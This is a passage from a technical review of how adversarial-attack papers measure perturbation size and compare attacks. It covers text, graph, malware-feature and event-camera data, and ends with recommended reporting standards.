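Many attacks on text only replace words, and their papers usually report the share of words changed. *LBA* (2026), which attacks models that reveal only their final answer, still uses this measure, together with a score for similarity of meaning. To calculate such a score, a neural network called a sentence encoder turns each text into a list of numbers, its embedding. The similarity of two embeddings u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

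cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

It equals 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction.

The share of words changed does not depend on what the words mean. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, observe that word changes with the same L0 count can preserve a meaning or reverse it. Replacing "good" with "great" and replacing it with "bad" both change one word. Counting character edits is worse, because it places "bad" (three edits) closer to "good" than "great" (four edits).

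Embeddings often fail to solve this problem when someone inserts "not". Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared nine encoders on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People had rated the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" 0.96 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. The encoders scored the paraphrase between 0.82 and 0.95, and a negated version of the original headline between 0.93 and 0.97. Eight of the nine scored the negation as closer than the paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. Edit distance in words also puts the negation closer, since the paraphrase takes three edits and inserting "not" takes one.

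The encoders did better on average than on this headline. Among sentence pairs that people rated at least 0.8, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in 77 percent of cases. Among pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, the negation scored higher about half the time.

In a long text, a single "not" can have even less influence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two versions of a 44-word sentence, one with "very well" added. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) warns that BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual words, could also fail to detect that an adjective has been replaced with its opposite.

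A similarity score is hard to interpret without knowing the encoder. For pairs that people considered unrelated, most of Cao's encoders gave scores between 0.2 and 0.8, but one family gave scores between 0.6 and 1. A score of 0.8 from that family may therefore be very weak evidence that a pair is similar.

*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) reports both edit size and similarity of meaning for attacks on language models that review scientific papers. Attacks that replaced words had modification rates of about 7 to 14 percent, measured in characters, and BERTScores above 0.98. An attack that rewrote the style of whole sentences had a rate of over 130 percent and a BERTScore of 0.86. A rate above 100 percent is possible if the researchers divided the edit distance by the original length. The new sentences must then have been at least 1.3 times as long as the old ones on average, because the edit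 distance cannot exceed the length of the longer text. The paper calls most of the changes faithful to the original meaning, but a BERTScore of 0.98 is weak evidence of this if text with the opposite meaning can score as high.

### Stricter thresholds and far fewer successes

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined how similar two texts must be for people to agree that they have the same meaning. They studied TextFooler and GeneticAttack, which replace words with supposed synonyms until a classifier makes a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree", people rated whether the changes preserved the meaning. The average rating was 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack.

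In one case, TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" in a film review to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier's label changed from positive to negative, which was arguably correct for the new wording.

The wording of the question also matters. People may call two sentences "similar" if they differ by only a few words, even when they mean different things, so Morris and colleagues asked whether the changes preserved the meaning.

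The researchers then kept TextFooler's search method but made its limits stricter. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, set the minimum for whole sentences at 0.98, and added a grammar checker. They chose both thresholds to match human judgements, and the average ratings rose from between 3.1 and 3.4 to between 3.9 and 4.2. The attack success rate collapsed:

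| Dataset | Original limits | Stricter limits |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| MR (single sentences from film reviews) | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI (whether one sentence follows from another) | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MNLI (the same task) | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Most of the drop came from the threshold for individual words. Removing only that threshold brought the success rate to between 53 and 87 percent. Removing only the sentence threshold brought it to between 23 and 45 percent, and removing only the grammar checker hardly changed it.

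The share of words changed would have been a poor indicator of this. In a separate comparison on the MR sentences, the stricter limits reduced that share from 18.9 to 11.1 percent and the success rate from 91.1 to 10.6 percent.

That comparison also reversed the ranking of the two attacks. TextFooler had the higher published success rate, but its limits were looser. Under the same limits, GeneticAttack's search method succeeded more often than TextFooler's, by 95.0 to 91.1 percent with the loose limits and 12.0 to 10.6 percent with the strict ones. The second gap is only 14 texts out of 1,000, and GeneticAttack's search queried the model at least 40 times as often.

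A larger survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), suggests that the problem goes beyond these two attacks. In it, 378 people read texts altered by nine word-based attacks. They labeled 72 percent of the altered texts correctly, compared with 89 percent of the originals. For five of the attacks, readers would mislabel more than a quarter of the texts. The correct label may therefore have changed in some of the texts counted as successful attacks.

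Later work has not settled on strict thresholds. In tests reported in *LBA*, an earlier attack called HQA-Attack changed between 10 and 34 percent of the words, and the similarity scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.93. These scores are well below 0.98, although a threshold chosen for one encoder may not suit another. *LBA* also uses the language model GPT-4o to check whether the original labels still fit the altered texts, which is a more direct test than a similarity score.

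### Guarantees under edit distance

Many methods that prove a classifier's robustness assume that all inputs have the same length, so they cannot cover insertions or deletions. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, get around this by calculating how much a single character edit can change the classifier's scores. Let the margin be the lead of the highest-scoring class over another class, and let G be the most that one edit can change it. The answer is then safe for up to

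⌊margin / G⌋

edits, where the brackets mean rounding down. The smallest result over all the other classes is the certified radius. With a margin of 2.6 and G = 1, for example, no two edits can overturn the answer.

On AG-News, a collection of news texts, their classifier was correct and provably stayed correct under any single edit for 38.8 percent of the texts, and under any two edits for 13.9 percent. These guarantees cover every possible edit, so real attacks may succeed less often than the figures suggest.

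Huang and colleagues use randomized smoothing and create the copies by deleting tokens at random. This also protects against insertions and replacements, because deletions can reduce an original text and its altered version to the same shorter text. Long texts can usually lose a larger share of their tokens and remain recognizable, so AdaptDel deletes a larger share from them.

They report that this increased the average certified radius by more than 50 percent, and the median number of texts covered by the guarantee by up to 30 orders of magnitude. The second increase may represent only a few more edits. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10 million ways to replace one token in a 200-token text, and each of the next few replacements multiplies the number of possible texts by at least two million, so a factor of 10³⁰ takes about five more edits. Counting texts still lets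 the researchers compare their guarantee with one under Hamming distance, which covers only texts of the same length.

The certified radius also counts all edits equally, although they affect the guarantee differently. In *CERT-ED* (2024), the fixed-rate method that AdaptDel extends, the guarantee is weakest when every edit is a replacement, because a replacement removes one token and adds another. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also identifies replacements as the worst case. A classifier with a certified radius of three may therefore resist more than three insertions.

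None of these guarantees accounts for meaning. Replacing one character turns "The film is not good" into "The film is now good". If a film-review classifier has a certified radius of one character on the first sentence, it must give both sentences the same label, which will be wrong for one of them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that edit distance is only a "syntactic surrogate" for similarity of meaning. A small certified radius is still useful against typing errors, most of which leave the meaning intact.

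### Budgets for links in a graph

A graph consists of nodes and the links, or edges, between them. In a citation network, the nodes are papers and the links are citations. A graph neural network can predict a paper's topic from its features and those of the papers linked to it. The links can be stored as a square binary grid with a 1 wherever two nodes are connected, so researchers usually measure an attack by its L0 count. If links have no direction, each one appears twice in the grid, and changing one link changes two cells.

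A global budget limits how many links the attacker may add or remove in the whole graph, and a local budget limits the number for each node. Global budgets are often a small percentage of all links. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (Gosch, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of Cora, a citation network with 5,278 links. A budget of 5 percent allows 263 changes anywhere in the network, enough to cut off about 130 papers with two links each.

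A local budget has a similar weakness. Removing two links isolates a node that has only two, but removes 2 percent of the links of a node with 100. Most nodes in real networks have few links, so even a small fixed budget is often enough to replace all of a node's neighbours.

Some researchers also require the attack to preserve a property of the whole graph, such as how many nodes have one link, two links and so on. Gosch and colleagues show that this is not enough, because an attacker could repeatedly swap the endpoints of two links until the whole graph is rewired, without changing any node's number of links. Retiming attacks on event data exploit a similar gap when they keep the number of events at each pixel constant.

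### Testing whether the budgets preserve the label

People can tell what an altered photograph shows, but they cannot easily do the same with a large graph. Gosch and colleagues therefore generated artificial graphs for which they could calculate the best possible answer. Each training graph had 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes had a 0.63 percent chance of being linked if they were in the same class and a 0.15 percent chance otherwise. The average node therefore had about three links within its class and fewer than one outside it, similar to Cora. Each node also had numerical features that gave some information about its class.

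Because the researchers knew these probabilities, they could calculate which class was more likely for any node, given its features and links. They treated that class as the correct label. They then linked each test node to several nodes from the other class and checked how often the correct label changed:

| Links added to the node | Features alone 68% accurate | Features alone 93% accurate | Features alone 99% accurate |
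|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 25.7% | 3.4% |
| As many as it had | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
| Two more than it had | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |

Two added links are enough to change the label of a quarter of the nodes when the features are weak, but even a large budget rarely does so when the features are strong. The same number of links can therefore be a reasonable budget for one dataset and far too large for another.

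A model that keeps its original answer after the correct label has changed is making an error, but conventional tests count this error as robustness. Gosch and colleagues call it over-robustness. In one test, predictions from node features alone were 59 percent accurate, and for each node the attacker could change as many links as the node had. Over-robustness made up 30.3 percent of the measured robustness of a graph convolutional network, a common type of graph model. Adding a step that uses the known labels of nearby nodes reduced this share to 20.9 percent.

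Correcting for over-robustness did not change which models ranked as most robust under strong attacks, but it could change the ranking considerably under weak ones. The researchers could not calculate the best answer on Cora-ML, a real citation network. But among papers with only one link, the median prediction stayed the same after more than ten changes, and the researchers suspect that over-robustness explains the most resistant predictions.

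Their definition of the correct label suits a model that has to judge from the graph alone. But a genetics paper remains about genetics after someone adds ten false citations to it. The changed label means that the evidence now points to the wrong topic, and no model that receives only this evidence can be expected to do better. Someone searching for the paper would still regard the attack as a success.

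### Features that an attacker can add but not remove

Some malware detectors represent a program as a binary vector, a list with 1 for each feature the program has and 0 for each it lacks. DREBIN, a detector for Android apps, uses features such as the permissions an app requests and the web addresses it contains. The obvious measure of perturbation size is the number of changed features (L0).

An attacker may be able to add a feature but not remove it, because the program might need it to work. The deletion budget is then zero, in the terms of Bojchevski and colleagues, who use separate budgets for additions and deletions in sparse data. Distance also depends on direction, as it does for text when only deletions are allowed, because an attacker who can turn one vector into another by adding three features can't remove them to turn it back.

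A change to the vector is also not yet a change to a program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space, which contains the vectors, from the problem space, which contains the actual programs. A new function call needs valid parameters and may depend on other code, and these can bring further features with them. If x is the original vector and δ the intended change, the vector of the altered program is

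x + δ + η

where η contains the side-effect features, the extra changes needed to keep the program valid.

Suppose the intended change adds three features to a program and the supporting code adds five more. The perturbation then has an L0 count of 8. If another program already has four of these eight features, the same addition has an L0 count of 4. The size of an addition in feature space therefore depends on the program as well as on what someone adds to it.

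*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) describes side-effect features in network traffic, where the attacker has to modify real packets. Adding one packet, for example, can change the packet count, the total amount of data and the average packet size, which may all be separate features.

### More changed features, but similar programs

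Pierazzi and colleagues tested how well the number of changed features reflects how hard an attack is. They used about 170,000 Android apps and two detectors: DREBIN and Sec-SVM, a version of DREBIN modified to force attackers to change more features. They altered malicious apps that the detectors had caught and required that the apps still work.

Sec-SVM forced the researchers to change more features than the other detector did. But with both detectors, every app that their software could process without an error eventually evaded detection. General statistics of the altered apps also differed little between the two. The researchers conclude that measuring an attacker's effort with an Lp norm overestimates how much protection Sec-SVM provides.

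The experiment supports this conclusion, within limits. The researchers did not cap the number of changed features, so the results show that having to change more features did not stop the attack. They do not establish that the number of changes is unrelated to effort, and evading Sec-SVM did shift the program statistics somewhat towards higher values. Sec-SVM's extra protection also came with a lower detection rate. Before any attack, it caught 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious apps in the test set, while DREBIN caught 5,330.

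Counting changed features can also understate how much a program has changed. A vector that records only whether a web address is present stays the same whether the program contains it once or a hundred times, so two different programs can have a distance of zero. Some vectors may also correspond to no working program. Similarly, different event recordings can produce the same grid, and some grids may correspond to no possible recording.

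A string of characters records a sentence exactly, so edit distance captures every change in wording, but it does not measure how much the meaning changes. Similarly, a graph's list of links can be complete without showing how much each link matters as evidence about a node. More precise data would therefore not fix the mismatch for text or graphs, although finer time bins would reduce it for events.

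Morris et al. and Pierazzi et al. respond to this mismatch by adding requirements that an altered input must meet. For text, these can cover meaning, grammar, character overlap, and whether a reader would suspect a change. For programs, they cover which changes the attacker can make, whether the program still behaves the same, whether it looks plausible to a person inspecting it, and whether the changes survive automatic processing. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so Pierazzi et al. define equivalence by a chosen set of tests. An attack's success rate then depends on how thorough those tests are, just as TextFooler's depended on its similarity thresholds.

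## Comparing attacks: success rates, averages and budget curves

Changing the denominator or the observer can reverse a ranking of attacks because it changes what counts as a small perturbation. The ranking can also change even when everyone counts flipped entries on the same grid, because success rates, means and medians summarise the same results differently, and some attacks search much longer than others.

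### An early benchmark

In 2022, Büchel and colleagues compared SpikeFool with their own versions of two earlier attacks, using 1,000 recordings per test. A query is a call to the network under attack:

| Dataset | Attack | Success | Median flips | Median queries | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | SpikeFool | 99.53% | 256 | 45 | 24.9 s |
| N-MNIST | Liang and colleagues | 100% | 865 | 2 | 0.69 s |
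| N-MNIST | Marchisio and colleagues | 74.41% | about 32,300 | 3 | 0.64 s |
| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool, sparsest setting | 97.61% | 116 | 17 | 2.9 s |
| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool, middle setting | 99.87% | 200 | 11 | 2.4 s |
| DVS Gesture | SpikeFool, least sparse setting | 100% | 311 | 11 | 2.6 s |
| DVS Gesture | Liang and colleagues | 99.77% | 1,345.5 | 9 | 0.53 s |
| DVS Gesture | Marchisio and colleagues | 92.44% | 227,343 | 2 | 0.14 s |

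SpikeFool needed the fewest flips on both datasets. The attack by Liang's group succeeded slightly more often on N-MNIST and was 36 times as fast. On DVS Gesture, it used almost as many queries as SpikeFool's middle setting but took less than a quarter of the time, so query counts do not measure all the computation.

The attacks also have different aims. SpikeFool is designed to keep the number of flips low, while the attack by Liang and colleagues stops at its first success without checking whether every flip was necessary. Some of its 865 flips on N-MNIST may therefore be unnecessary. Lun and colleagues later added a step to their own attack that removes such flips, which lowered its median on CIFAR10-DVS from 389.5 to 351.5 flips.

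Büchel's group reports that SpikeFool's perturbations are up to 11 times smaller than those of the attack by Liang's group. The largest ratio between median L0 sizes in the table is 1,345.5 to 116, or 11.6. In L2, which is the square root of the L0 count, the same two medians differ by a factor of only 3.4.

The factor of 11.6 also comes from the SpikeFool setting with the lowest success rate. It falls to 6.7 for the setting that succeeded on 99.87 percent of recordings, and to 4.3 for the one that succeeded on all of them. An attacker could try all three settings on each recording and keep the smallest successful perturbation. This would succeed on every recording with a median of at most about 116 flips, using roughly 40 queries per recording.

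### Recordings on which the attack fails

A failed attack has no successful perturbation to measure. If researchers leave failures out, the average perturbation size covers only the recordings the attack succeeded on, which are usually easier to attack.

Suppose attack C fools a network on five recordings with 50, 80, 120, 400 and 900 flips. Attack D needs 60, 90 and 130 flips on the first three and fails on the other two. D is worse on every recording, but its median number of flips over successful attacks is 90, compared with 120 for C.

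Counting each failure as an infinitely large perturbation fixes this and raises D's median to 130. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) follows this rule and also assigns a size of zero to inputs that the model misclassified before the attack. With both rules, the median is the budget at which the model's accuracy falls to 50 percent. *Robustness of Generalized Learning Vector Quantization Models against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) states the same rules formally.

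The zeros are useful for judging a model, but they lower the median. If a network classifies 85 of 100 recordings correctly, the other 15 count as zero. The median is then roughly the 35th smallest perturbation among the 85, instead of the 43rd.

Büchel and colleagues call the size of a failed attack "undefined", but they evidently ranked failures above all successes when calculating medians. They give no median for one attack that succeeded on 48.63 percent of N-MNIST recordings, because it failed more than half the time. If they had left failures out, they could still have calculated a median from the successes. Their medians therefore don't seem to favour attacks that often fail.

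The results of Lun and colleagues are harder to interpret. They attacked 100 recordings from each dataset, first with limits on the number of flips and then without one. These are their results for DVS Gesture, with the best rate for each limit among four ways of estimating gradients:

| Attack | Success below 200 flips | Success below 800 flips | Success without a limit | Mean flips | Median flips |
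|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lun and colleagues | 21% | 52% | 100% | 1,732 | 769.5 |
| SpikeFool | 3% | 16% | 69% | 2,762 | 1,908 |
| Liang and colleagues | 0% | 2% | 100% | 8,378 | 7,586.5 |
| Yao and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 71% | 9,820 | 8,521.5 |

SpikeFool failed on 31 recordings, so its mean would be infinite if failures counted as infinite. The published mean must either leave out the failures or use the size the perturbation had reached when the attack stopped. The attack by Yao's group, in the last row, succeeded on 71 recordings. The median of 71 whole numbers is a whole number, so the published median of 8,521.5 cannot have been calculated from the successes alone.

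The meaning of SpikeFool's median of 1,908 flips depends on how failures are counted. If they count as infinite, SpikeFool fooled the network on about 50 of the 100 recordings with no more than 1,908 flips. If the median covers only successes, the number is 35. If it includes failures at the size they had reached, the number could be anywhere from 19 to 50. Yu and colleagues later tested SpikeFool on a network of the same type with the same accuracy, and it succeeded on 18.9 percent of recordings with a budget of 2,000 flips. This is closest to the low figure of 19, although the two networks may have differed in other ways.

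An improvement to an attack can make its average look worse. When Lun and colleagues changed the error function of their attack on CIFAR10-DVS, its success rate rose from 69 to 72 percent, apparently with the limit of 800 flips. The median stayed at 450, but the mean rose from 656 to 679. They attribute the higher success rate to fixing vanished gradients. If the fix let the attack succeed on recordings where it had previously got stuck, the new mean may include harder recordings that the old one left out.

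### Curves that cross

A success-against-budget curve shows the share of inputs that an attack fools within each budget. Inputs that the attack never fools need no special rule because they just keep the curve below 100 percent.

Suppose attack A needs 4 flips on one input and 196 on another, while attack B needs 90 on each:

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success with 4 to 89 flips | 50% | 0% |
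| Success with 90 to 195 flips | 50% | 100% |
| Success with 196 flips or more | 100% | 100% |
| Mean L0 | 100 | 90 |
| Mean L2 | 8 | 9.49 |

Attack A is better at small budgets and attack B at medium ones. B is better by mean L0, but A is better by mean L2.

This happens because the mean size equals the area under the curve showing the fraction of inputs still correctly classified, and taking square roots to get L2 shrinks the part of the horizontal axis where A does badly more than the part where it does well. For A, both inputs survive up to 4 flips and one survives for another 192, so the area is 4 × 1 + 192 × 0.5 = 100. With L2 on the horizontal axis, these stretches have lengths 2 and 12, so the area is 2 × 1 + 12 × 0.5 = 8.

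Cinà and colleagues use such an area to score attacks over many budgets. For each input, they take the smallest perturbation found by any attack as the best known result. An attack scores 1 if its curve matches the curve of these best results, and 0 if it never fools the model within the range of budgets they consider. The range ends at the smallest budget that allows the best known perturbation for every input.

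In the example, the best results are 4 and 90 flips, so the range ends at 90. A matches the best results everywhere below 90 and scores 1. B succeeds on neither input below 90 and scores 0, even though it has the smaller mean count. The example is extreme because it has only two inputs, but it shows that the score does not measure how badly an attack performs beyond the end of the range.

Curves also cross in real experiments. On DVS Gesture, Lun's group found that SpikeFool beats the attack by Liang's group with a limit of 200 or 800 flips, but loses to it without a limit. The better choice of attack therefore depends on how many events the attacker can change.

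Comparisons between models have the same problem. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) compares five image classifiers at three fixed budgets and gets different rankings, because their curves cross several times. Scionis and colleagues found that changing the L2 budget moved 17 defences for small photographs at least five places in the ranking.

A curve can also show that a search has gone wrong, because a larger limit would never lower the success rate of a perfect search. In Yu and colleagues' joint attack on six networks, the success rate against a non-spiking ResNet18 on integer N-MNIST grids fell from 73.1 to 54.7 percent when the limit on the total shift doubled from 500 to 1,000 bins. Researchers can prevent such drops by running the attack at several budgets and counting an input as fooled at every budget above the smallest successful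 one.

### Does a moved event count once or twice?

Yu and colleagues used the same networks and nominal budgets to compare their retiming attack with SpikeFool and the attack by Lun's group. The budget limits the number of cells that change in the other two attacks, but in retiming it limits the number of moves, each of which can change two cells.

Readers can correct for the difference by taking retiming's success rate at half the budget. For the largest budgets on binary grids, the results are:

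| Dataset, budget and network | Retiming, one per move | Retiming, two per move | SpikeFool | Lun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST, 400, ConvNet | 98.5% | 13.0% | 98.9% | 97.4% |
| N-MNIST, 400, ResNet18 | 100% | 78.9% | 69.7% | 98.8% |
| N-MNIST, 400, VGGSNN | 99.8% | 18.3% | 69.5% | 72.4% |
| DVS Gesture, 4,000, ResNet18 | 98.5% | 67.9% | 72.9% | 91.2% |
| DVS Gesture, 4,000, VGGSNN | 98.9% | 87.2% | 25.5% | 85.0% |
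| CIFAR10-DVS, 4,000, ResNet18 | 80.0% | 42.0% | 93.0% | 100% |

Retiming leads in four of the six rows when each move counts as one unit, but in only one row when each move counts as two. A move counts as at most two units, so the correct figures lie between the two retiming columns. These figures would be easy to calculate from the altered recordings, but the comparison tables list only the budgets.

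A retimed event can reasonably count as one edit or two, because an attacker who can change timestamps makes one edit per move, while one who can only insert and delete events needs two. But the paper's claim that retiming is often stronger than the other attacks on N-MNIST and DVS Gesture depends heavily on counting each move as one edit.

Even with that measure, the ranking depends on the budget. On the N-MNIST ConvNet with a budget of 200, the attack by Lun's group had the highest success rate, 64.7 percent, and retiming had the lowest, 13.0 percent. With a budget of 400, SpikeFool came first and the attack by Lun's group came last, although all three were within 1.5 percentage points of each other.

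On integer grids, single changes can also differ in size. To adapt the attack by Lun's group, Yu and colleagues let it insert the dataset's mean event value into a cell, and counted each insertion as one change. On N-MNIST with ResNet18, retiming reached a success rate of 86.1 percent with 200 moves, while the adapted attack reached 48.3 percent with 200 changed cells and 97.3 percent with 400. Counting each move as two changes therefore reverses the order here too.

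Comparing results from different papers is even riskier. On N-MNIST, with a budget of 200, the attack by Lun's group succeeded about equally often in the original paper (63 percent) and in Yu's tests (64.7 percent). On CIFAR10-DVS, it fooled a ResNet18 on 82 percent of recordings with fewer than 800 flips in the original paper, but on only 62 percent with 1,000 flips in Yu's tests. SpikeFool's success rate was also lower in Yu's tests, at 55 percent instead of 70. Both groups used ten bins and 100 recordings, and their networks were about equally accurate.

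### How long the attack may search

An attack that searches longer can find smaller perturbations without being a better method. Cinà and colleagues therefore give every attack the same query limit, counting each run of the network and each gradient calculation as a query. If an attack reaches the limit, they use the best perturbation it has found. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes the same approach, which also averages each attack's scores over a varied set of models.

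A limit on iterations is no substitute for a limit on computation, because the work per iteration varies greatly. Each iteration of the attack by Liang and colleagues runs the network once and calculates one gradient, and they allowed 25 iterations. Lun and colleagues stopped attacks after 500 iterations. Their own attack tests 10 candidate flips in the first iteration, 20 in the second, and so on, running the network once for each candidate. An attack that used all 500 iterations would need about 1.25 million runs.

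The search method can also greatly affect the measured perturbation size. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) introduced an attack that fooled a robust MNIST model using perturbations with a median L2 size of 1.15, compared with 3.24 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. The paper also plots attack performance against the number of queries, which shows how much each attack gains from a longer search.

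Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks and found that some implementations of the same attack performed very differently. They also found five programming errors. These findings are a reason for caution about the 2022 benchmark, in which Büchel's group compared its own attack with its own implementations of two others.

### The same problem in measuring defences

Büchel and colleagues trained networks for DVS Gesture to resist attacks and then attacked them with SpikeFool:

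| Strength of robustness training | Accuracy without attack | Attack success | Median flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.23% | 98.19% | 438 |
| 0.01 | 81.36% | 98.78% | 511 |
| 0.05 | 75.27% | 97.65% | 1,434 |
| 0.1 | 73.16% | 95.46% | 1,316 |

The success rate stayed above 95 percent, even though the two stronger kinds of training roughly tripled the median number of flips the attack needed. The success rate is a poor measure of a network's resistance here because SpikeFool has no fixed budget and keeps searching until it succeeds or gives up.

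The median fell from 1,434 to 1,316 between the last two rows, and the success rate also fell. Leaving failed attacks out of the median would explain little of its drop, because only about 2 percent more of the attacks failed. The strongest training may have worked less well. The medians also depend on SpikeFool, and another attack might find smaller perturbations on the trained networks.

Success rates can mislead in the opposite direction when a defence makes the model less accurate. This table compares the network that Yu and colleagues trained against one-bin shifts on binary gesture grids with a normally trained one, using accuracies for the normal network calculated from its published success rates:

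| Events moved | Normal network: accuracy | Normal network: attack success | Trained network: accuracy | Trained network: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | – | 22.9% | – |
| Up to 1,000 | 42.1% | 55.8% | 19.5% | 15.1% |
| Up to 2,000 | 12.2% | 87.2% | 16.7% | 27.3% |
| Up to 4,000 | 1.0% | 98.9% | 10.4% | 54.5% |

The trained network has a lower attack success rate than the normal network at every budget. But the success rate is calculated only on recordings classified correctly before the attack, and the trained network misclassifies most recordings even without one. At budgets of up to 1,000 moves, the normal network classifies more than twice as many recordings correctly as the trained network. Their accuracy curves cross somewhere between 1,000 and 2,000 moves.

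### What a comparison must state

Papers that compare attacks on event data should report the full success-against-budget curve, or the smallest perturbation found for each recording. They also need to state:

- **Representation.** The name of a dataset is not enough. For DVS Gesture, Liang and colleagues used 32 × 32 pixels and 60 bins of one millisecond, while Büchel and colleagues used 128 × 128 pixels and slices of 200 milliseconds. Papers should also say whether the grid is binary or integer.
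- **Bin width.** This should be in milliseconds, with a note on whether all bins are equally long. Du, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Raw Event-Based Adversarial Attacks for Spiking Neural Networks with Configurable Latencies*, compared attacks at several input latencies and found that latency affects the adversarial recordings.
- **Allowed moves and the goal.** An attack may add, delete or retime events, and may aim for any wrong answer or a particular one. With 8,000 moves on integer gesture grids, the attack by Yu and colleagues succeeded 95.9 percent of the time when any wrong answer counted. The rate was 47.2 percent when the target was always class 0, and 26.8 percent when it was random.
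- **Distance.** For retiming, papers should give both the number of moves and the number of changed cells. Averages should come with the unit, such as L0 or L2.
- **Denominator.** Any percentage needs the raw count beside it and a statement of what it is a share of.
- **Treatment of failures.** Failures should count as infinite in a median. If a mean covers only successes, the success rate must come from the same run. Papers should also say what they did with recordings that the network misclassified before the attack.
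- **Search effort.** This includes the number of network runs and gradient calculations, the running time, the number of restarts, and how the researchers chose each attack's settings. If an attack has several settings, its success rate and its median must come from the same one.
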